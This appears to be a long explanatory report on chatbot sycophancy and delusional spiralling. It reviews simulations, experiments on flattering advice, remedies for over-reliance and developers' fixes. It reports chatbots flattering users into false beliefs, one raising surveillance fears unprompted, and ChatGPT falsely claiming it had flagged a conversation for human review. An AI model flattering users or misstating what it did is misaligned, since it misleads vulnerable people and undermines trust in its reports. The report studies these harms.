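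Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π, the chatbot's rate of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when π was 0.1, and it happened in half of the conversations when the chatbot always flattered. For comparison, they cite a study that found leading models gave sycophantic answers 50% to 70% of the time.

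False information alone explains only part of this. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said, also misled some users, but fewer at every π above zero.

The researchers then told the user that the chatbot might be flattering her, but not how often. She had to estimate that from its replies while also trying to answer the original question. She did much better than before. If the chatbot flattered her most of the time, she noticed and stopped relying on it. She was most at risk from a chatbot that flattered her half the time or less, because it was informative often enough to deserve some trust. A chatbot that chose among true facts was harder to detect than one that made things up, and it misled her more often.

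The paper's title says that sycophancy can cause delusional spiralling "even in ideal Bayesians". This is true but easy to misread, because the high rates come from users who wrongly believe that the chatbot is impartial. A user who knows about flattery, starts at 50% and correctly understands how the chatbot might behave can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of flattery she considers possible. That is far below one in two, though it could still be a lot of people if hundreds of millions use chatbots.

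The starting point of 50% also matters. Few people start out thinking there is an even chance that assassins are coming for them. A user who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs 29 more reports for the falsehood than against it to become 99% sure of it, and she will seldom get the first. She voices opinions in proportion to how likely she thinks they are, so she nearly always voices the true one, and a chatbot that always flatters then makes her surer of it. She has only about a 0.3% chance of ever mentioning the suspicion. The model is therefore much better at explaining how people become certain about questions that already seem open than at explaining far-fetched beliefs.

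Real users are more vulnerable than the simulated user because they raise worries out of fear, and may bring one up every night while thinking it unlikely. A real chatbot can also raise a subject itself, as Ani did with surveillance in the BBC's account, whereas the simulated chatbot only responds to opinions the user has stated. The simulation also leaves out excessive time with the chatbot and withdrawal from friends, which Chandra and colleagues acknowledge are often part of real cases.

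### Flattering advice about real quarrels

Experiments on real people have involved much milder beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattering advice changes how people see their own disputes. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often.

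One source of test questions was a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected 2,000 posts in which the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The Decoder gives the example of someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

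The published paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people. An earlier version by Cheng and colleagues (2025) describes two of them in detail. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read either a flattering reply or one that matched the forum's vote. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot to endorse people's actions either about as often as commercial models do or less often.

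| Effect of the flattering version (seven-point scales) | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Flattery changed people's beliefs about their own conflicts about half as much as their beliefs about imagined ones, perhaps because people know far more about their own. Even so, a single conversation shifted their view of who was right in their own conflict by one point.

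The chatbot had no access to the other person's side of these conflicts. The flattering version was also less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view, which may explain why it made people less willing to apologise. Participants still rated its answers about 9% better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects hardly changed when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI.

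In these experiments, unlike in the chat logs, researchers decided at random who got the flattering chatbot, so the results show that agreement can make people surer of their own account. But both groups in the live experiment talked to a chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the less flattering version making people doubt themselves. Nobody had independently judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so greater confidence wasn't always a mistake. The researchers also deliberately chose disputes with fairly low stakes, and a one-point shift on a seven-point scale about a quarrel with a flatmate doesn't show that a chatbot's agreement could lead someone to pick up a hammer.

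### Cause or amplifier

A chatbot causes a delusion if the person would not have developed one without it. It amplifies a delusion the person would have had anyway if it makes them hold it more firmly or for longer, or makes it affect their behaviour more. Psychiatrists disagree about which is more common, and some cases may be neither.

The most sceptical view is that chatbots supply only the subject matter of a delusion. People with psychosis have long built new technology into their beliefs. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who thought an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. On this view, someone who now believes that ChatGPT is sending him messages would have become ill anyway, and in 1960 would have believed the same of his television.

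The neuropsychiatrist Tom Pollak told the Pulitzer Center that people have had delusions about machines for a very long time, but that probably for the first time "the delusions are now happening with the machines". Unlike a television, which never answered a viewer who thought it was talking about him, the chatbot Ani replied to Hourican and gave him names, a company and a deadline.

In *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, says that such cases are rare and more likely in people who already have mental health problems, but can also happen to people who don't. These users typically spend hours with a chatbot and give up human company, and often sleep or food as well. If so, the chatbot could do harm partly by keeping someone awake, whatever it tells them. The long hours could equally be an early symptom of mania.

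Mehta and colleagues suggest how amplifying a belief could amount to causing an illness. Odd beliefs are fairly common in the general population. Clinical delusions differ mainly in how much they preoccupy someone, how firmly the person holds them and how much distress they cause. A chatbot that discusses a passing suspicion with someone every night for two weeks could increase all three. It would then have both amplified the belief and caused the illness.

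In 2026, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published a case report about a man with no psychiatric history. Hourican also had no history of delusions, mania or psychosis, and neither did Jim, another Grok user, whom the Pulitzer Center interviewed. These cases suggest that people without a psychiatric diagnosis can also be at risk. They are weaker evidence that the chatbot was the cause, because anyone who develops a psychotic illness has no history of it before the first episode.

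Østergaard and two colleagues also searched the patient notes of a large psychiatric service and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. The patients were already in psychiatric care, so their cases are better evidence that chatbots can worsen an existing illness than that they can start one.

How the beliefs ended may be more informative than how they began. Psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. Yet James recognised his own situation within a few paragraphs of a newspaper article, and similar stories helped Hourican to recover. Beliefs that end this way seem less like a typical psychotic illness and more like the result of bad information from a trusted source, which would give the chatbot a larger role in causing them. But recovery may also have begun first, since someone who is already recovering may be readier to see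 himself in such a story.

In another of the BBC's cases, a neurologist in Japan, whom it calls Taka, started using ChatGPT to discuss his work and came to believe that he had invented a groundbreaking medical app, and later that he could read minds. He says that on a train home ChatGPT confirmed his fear that there was a bomb in his backpack, though the logs he shared do not cover that conversation. Whatever started his delusions, they continued after he stopped using ChatGPT, and he became more manic. He attacked his wife and spent two months in hospital. His wife, who later read the conversations on his phone, called ChatGPT "a confidence engine". OpenAI told the BBC that it trains its models to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support, and that its newer models do this well.

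More cases of this kind will not settle the dispute, because every collection so far consists of people who were noticed after things had gone wrong. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues reviewed 17 cases from news articles. The BBC spoke to 14 people, and the Human Line Project had gathered 414 cases from 31 countries. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. None of these collections includes similar people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well, or people who became ill without using one.

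Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among 100 million chatbot users, that makes 25,000 people a year, and many of them will have talked to a chatbot as they fell ill. Some of their logs would contain delusions and agreeable replies even if the replies had made no difference. A few hundred reported cases are therefore compatible with chatbots causing no psychosis, but also with their causing thousands of cases that nobody has reported.

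Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions in volunteers, but they could compare how patients in a first episode used chatbots before becoming ill with how other people of the same age and background used them. They could also study the effects of changes companies make to their chatbots. In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. If flattery causes delusions, hospitals should have seen more new cases among ChatGPT users soon after the update than in the months before it, though an increase lasting only a few weeks would be hard to detect.

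## What reduces misplaced trust

A good remedy lowers people's reliance on a chatbot's wrong answers without lowering their reliance on its right ones, a result that researchers call appropriate reliance. A warning that made people ignore everything a chatbot wrote would end over-trust, but they would also ignore its correct answers. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers look at cases in which the advice disagrees with a person's first answer.

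### Two remedies that cut over-trust equally

Suppose 200 people answer a yes-or-no question and an AI contradicts each of them. The AI is right in 100 cases and wrong in the other 100.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct final answers | Right followed ÷ wrong followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 70 | 50 | 120 | 1.4 |
| Remedy A | 70 | 30 | 140 | 2.3 |
| Remedy B | 42 | 30 | 112 | 1.4 |

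Both remedies cut the number of people who follow wrong advice from 50 to 30. With remedy A, people follow right advice as often as before, so they get 20 more answers correct. Remedy B makes people 40% less likely to follow advice, right or wrong, and they get 8 fewer answers correct than with no remedy. The ratio in the last column stays at 1.4 under remedy B because people are no better at telling good advice from bad.

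When a chatbot makes claims about hidden facts it has no access to, few of those claims deserve trust, so a remedy that lowers trust in everything it says would work about as well as one that lowers trust only in its bad advice. But the same person may also ask the chatbot about drug doses or tenancy law, and a general loss of trust could lead them to reject good answers to those questions.

### Warnings and marked doubts

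*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many beans or sweets were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, randomly chosen to be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it, and a third saw the model's least certain words highlighted in red. The fourth saw the reasoning but had to work out the recommended answer themselves.

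These are the results for the logic questions, leaving out people who already agreed with the advice:

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three remedies lowered reliance on wrong advice, but only the reminder improved the ratio by more than chance would readily explain. On the jars, none improved it by that much. Leaving out the final figure there came close to remedy B. The share of people who moved towards the advice at all fell from 85% to 57% when the advice was unhelpful, but also from 91% to 67% when it would have helped. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they made the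 right choice.

The reminder may not keep working. Participants saw it only a few times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore a warning that never changes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes two other experiments with discouraging results for general warnings. In a trial where medical students used ChatGPT to make diagnoses, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far they followed its advice. In the other experiment, telling people beforehand that AI is an unreliable source lowered their general trust in it, but specific false claims still influenced them just as much.

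Telling people where a system tends to fail seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which this helped people spot errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. For claims about a user's own life, an equivalent notice might be "this chatbot cannot see anything outside this conversation", so that users know which statements to doubt. Their review does not include a test of such a notice.

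### Source links and visible contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested links to sources with 308 people, who answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. Each of the system's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
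|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The wrong answers were so convincing because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links alone lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and, if anything, raised agreement with right ones. But chatbots usually explain their answers, and people agreed with wrong answers almost as often when they saw both links and an explanation as when they saw neither.

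Of the 308 people shown links, 189 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Most people who clicked still gave the wrong answer, even though the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. Links also made people more confident in their answers, even when the AI was wrong.

Contradictions within an answer made people more careful. One wrong explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance, in only three of the twelve wrong explanations and none of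 the right ones, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also make people less likely to agree with a correct answer.

Sources help experts too, but can also mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer questions alone and then with an AI that cited medical literature. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors also judged whether each citation supported the AI's answer. When the AI was right and a doctor had been wrong, the doctor switched to the AI's answer 76.9% of the time if a citation seemed to support it and 34.0% if none did. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a citation seemed to support the AI, compared with 23 of 25 if none did.

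These last numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged which cases counted as supported. A doctor already persuaded by the answer may have read the citation more generously. Even so, the finding matters for personal claims. A chatbot can easily cite an accurate article about how stalkers hide tracking devices, and a worried reader may take it as evidence that there is one in her car.

### Steps that make people think first

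Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick decision, such as asking people to say why a suggestion might be wrong before they accept it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), these steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less, and they mainly helped people who already enjoyed hard thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions may have strengthened people's bias towards the machine's answer.

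The content of the step probably matters, since a delay or an extra click gives people nothing new to reason about. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer can help them recognise flawed claims.

Training people beforehand is another option. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a workshop on AI with school science tasks. Students who had taken it were about 15 percentage points less likely to accept a suggested prompt for the AI. The difference came mostly from vague prompts, which tended to lead to answers that were harder to judge. This is promising, but it may not carry over to what machines tell people about their own lives, because students working on a science exercise can eventually learn the right answer.

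### People who could check and still over-relied

In most of these experiments, people could use only what the researchers gave them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let 199 people use any source they liked, including search engines and other chatbots. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot gave them the right answer to three and a wrong answer to the other three, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

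Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, while 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Yazan and colleagues count this as over-reliance, because people were using the chatbot to check its own answer.

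*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports a small preliminary study suggesting that questioning a chatbot's answers can achieve little. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT's help, then tried again with suggested follow-ups, such as asking for sources or telling it that it was wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

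In the larger experiment by Yazan and colleagues, opening more web pages did not predict better answers. This result may not apply to web searches in general, because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so people who searched would often have found the same mistake.

Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other AI tools as a way to check a chatbot's answers. In their study, people who used such tools more were more accurate overall, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used them more. The overall difference may therefore reflect who used the tools rather than any effect of checking. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, using other AI tools did not reliably predict accuracy.

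The experiment also tested tone by giving half of the participants a neutral chatbot and the other half one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to "dive in" further. The content was otherwise the same. The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer, which would turn a 50% chance into about 67%. It raised agreement with right answers by nearly as much, though that result could just about have been due to chance. Warmth seems to increase agreement in general, the opposite of remedy B's effect. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's tone when asked how they had decided whether to trust it.

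People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. People who knew more about chatbots and AI were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not reliably less accurate when it was right. However, the researchers did not teach anyone about chatbots, so something else about these participants may explain the result.

### Why checking helps less with private claims

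Every question in these experiments had an answer that somebody could look up or work out. You usually can't check a claim that a colleague is secretly following you in this way. If nobody wrote down what the colleague did on Thursday evening, a search would find nothing whether or not he followed you.

People can check some parts of what a machine tells them about their lives, but confirming those parts can make the rest seem true, as it did for Adam Hourican. Links encourage this kind of checking because they lead to published information, such as a company's address. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) found that people regularly used evidence to check an AI's verdicts on factual claims, though less often when the AI also gave a written explanation. A person can check a private claim just as carefully against every available source and still learn nothing about the part that matters.

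### Three questions to ask about a personal claim

The idea of access suggests a practical test for any statement a machine makes about your life:

1. Could it have known this?
2. What would look different if it were false?
3. Who could find out independently?

Suppose a woman going through a divorce tells a chatbot that she has seen a silver car near her office twice. It replies, "The car belongs to a private investigator. Your husband's solicitor hired him, and he knows you take the 7.42 train."

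**Did the chatbot have access to the evidence?** She had typed the detail about the car herself, and she had mentioned her train a few weeks earlier. Finding out who owns the car would take a registration record or a witness, and finding out who hired the investigator would take the solicitor's files. The chatbot has access to none of these. If it claims to have checked, she should look at the list of tools in the product's documentation instead of asking it again, because a chatbot can falsely claim to have done something. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) gives an example. When Allan Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him and asked it to report the conversation, it replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do that.

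**What would look different if the belief were false?** Suppose a woman thinks an investigator is following her because she keeps seeing the same car near her office. She would also keep seeing it there if its owner worked nearby, so a third sighting means little. A sighting outside her sister's house, 40 miles away, would mean much more. If she would see an investigator's car there on one visit in five, and a local worker's on one in a thousand, seeing the same number plate would make the odds that she is being followed 200 times higher. Five visits without seeing it would cut the odds to about a third of what they were.

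Some people can get information that doesn't come from her account. The receptionist at her office may know whose car it is, the police can look up the number plate, and a mechanic can search her own car for a tracker. A second chatbot would have only her account to go on, as would a friend who only hears the story, although the friend may think of an explanation she has missed. She shouldn't confront the driver, who may be a stranger or dangerous.

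The message fails on the first question, so it should not change the estimate she formed from her two sightings. Researchers have not yet tested these questions on frightened people. The experiments on forcing functions suggest that the questions would help people more if they enjoy careful thinking, and a person in a crisis may not ask them at all.

### What developers have changed

Since users often won't check what chatbots tell them, much depends on the replies themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The change was meant to help the model recognise distress more reliably and guide people towards real-world help, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* explains that the company writes detailed guides to good and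 bad replies, then uses them to train and score the model. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* reports that the update also sends sensitive conversations to safer models and suggests breaks.

OpenAI's figures show a large improvement in ChatGPT's replies. In real conversations that suggested psychosis or mania, the share of replies that broke the company's rules fell by 65%, according to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*. Experts counted 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that in a separate set of test conversations about psychosis, the share of replies that followed the rules rose from 27% to 92%.

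The test result probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The figures for real use are easy to misread as worse than they are. OpenAI's overall reduction of 65% to 80% applies only to the replies that fell short. If 100 replies in 10,000 fell short before, between 20 and 35 would do so now, which is at most 0.35%. heise online's *ChatGPT* inferred from the same reduction that more than 20% of all replies still fell short. All of these figures describe the update as a whole, so they can't show whether the suggested breaks made any difference.

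A message may look harmless on its own but worrying in the context of the whole conversation. In 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that build up over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, so there is no sign that they make ordinary answers worse. So far, the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they could miss a user who slowly becomes convinced that someone is watching him but doesn't mention violence or suicide.

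Anthropic has worked on sycophancy, a problem closer to unverifiable personal claims. Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* reports that Anthropic found Claude sycophantic in 25% of conversations seeking relationship guidance, compared with 9% in other areas. A common fault was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Anthropic then added training data on relationship guidance for Claude Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic in such conversations half as often as Opus 4.6 and also improved in other areas. Earlier, the Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 in automated tests of sycophancy and of encouraging delusions, according to Anthropic's figures in *Protecting well being of users*. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well as its earlier models on users' wellbeing.

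These figures come from companies testing their own products, and none measures how often a model admits that it can't know something. A reply can also do well on one measure and badly on another. A rater in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* noticed that ChatGPT-5 sometimes redirected a user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their own features and regularly testing whether they describe their abilities honestly. Moore and colleagues also want companies to limit chatbots' false claims of sentience or ability, which all 19 users they studied had received.

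Detecting a dangerous conversation helps only if someone acts on it. Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Yet when Brooks wrote to the company about serious psychological harm, its support staff explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could read flagged conversations and intervene in the chat, but this would need far more staff and would give strangers access to very private messages.

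Better models may not be enough on their own. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,298 people used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Those people did no better than people using their usual sources. A chatbot that correctly states the limits of its knowledge could fail in the same way if users don't take in what it tells them.

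### When the danger is real

Some people who tell a chatbot that they are being followed are right. Telling them "there is no evidence that anyone is following you" is as unfounded as confirming their fears, and may be false, because they may have just given the chatbot evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 people who report being followed really are. A chatbot that reassures everyone will mislead the 100 who are in danger, while one that confirms every fear will mislead the other 900. If both groups describe their situations similarly, the chatbot can't tell them apart, so it needs a reply that is sound for both.

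Such a reply starts by saying what the chatbot can't check and asking whether the user is safe. For the woman who saw the silver car, it might begin, "I can't find out who owns that car, so I can't tell you whether anyone is following you. Are you safe right now?" If she feels threatened, she needs the emergency number before any discussion of how likely it is that she's being followed.

The chatbot can then ask what she saw, when and where, without implying that there is an investigator. It should also ask whether anyone has threatened her, tracked her before or had access to her phone, because these facts change how likely the danger is. It can mention possible ordinary explanations, as long as it doesn't choose one for her.

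It can help her most by directing her to people who can investigate, such as the police, a stalking or domestic abuse service, or a mechanic. It can also offer general safety advice. If her husband may have spyware on her phone, she should look for help on a different device. If she finds a tracker, she should ask the police or a support service what to do before removing it, because removing it could alert whoever put it there and destroy evidence.

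The hardest part is advice that helps one group but may harm the other. Police and support services can use a dated record of incidents, but keeping one could lead a person with a growing delusion to watch the street all day. One compromise is to write down only what happened, include the quiet days that a frightened person tends to forget, and agree on a date to show the record to a particular person. That limits the watching and lets someone else judge the whole pattern.

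The chatbot should also ask about sleep and suggest seeing a doctor if she has hardly slept for days or feels her thoughts racing. It should still take her report seriously, because being stalked can keep someone awake, and a person with a mental illness can have a real stalker. Even if she sees a doctor, she should still have the car checked.
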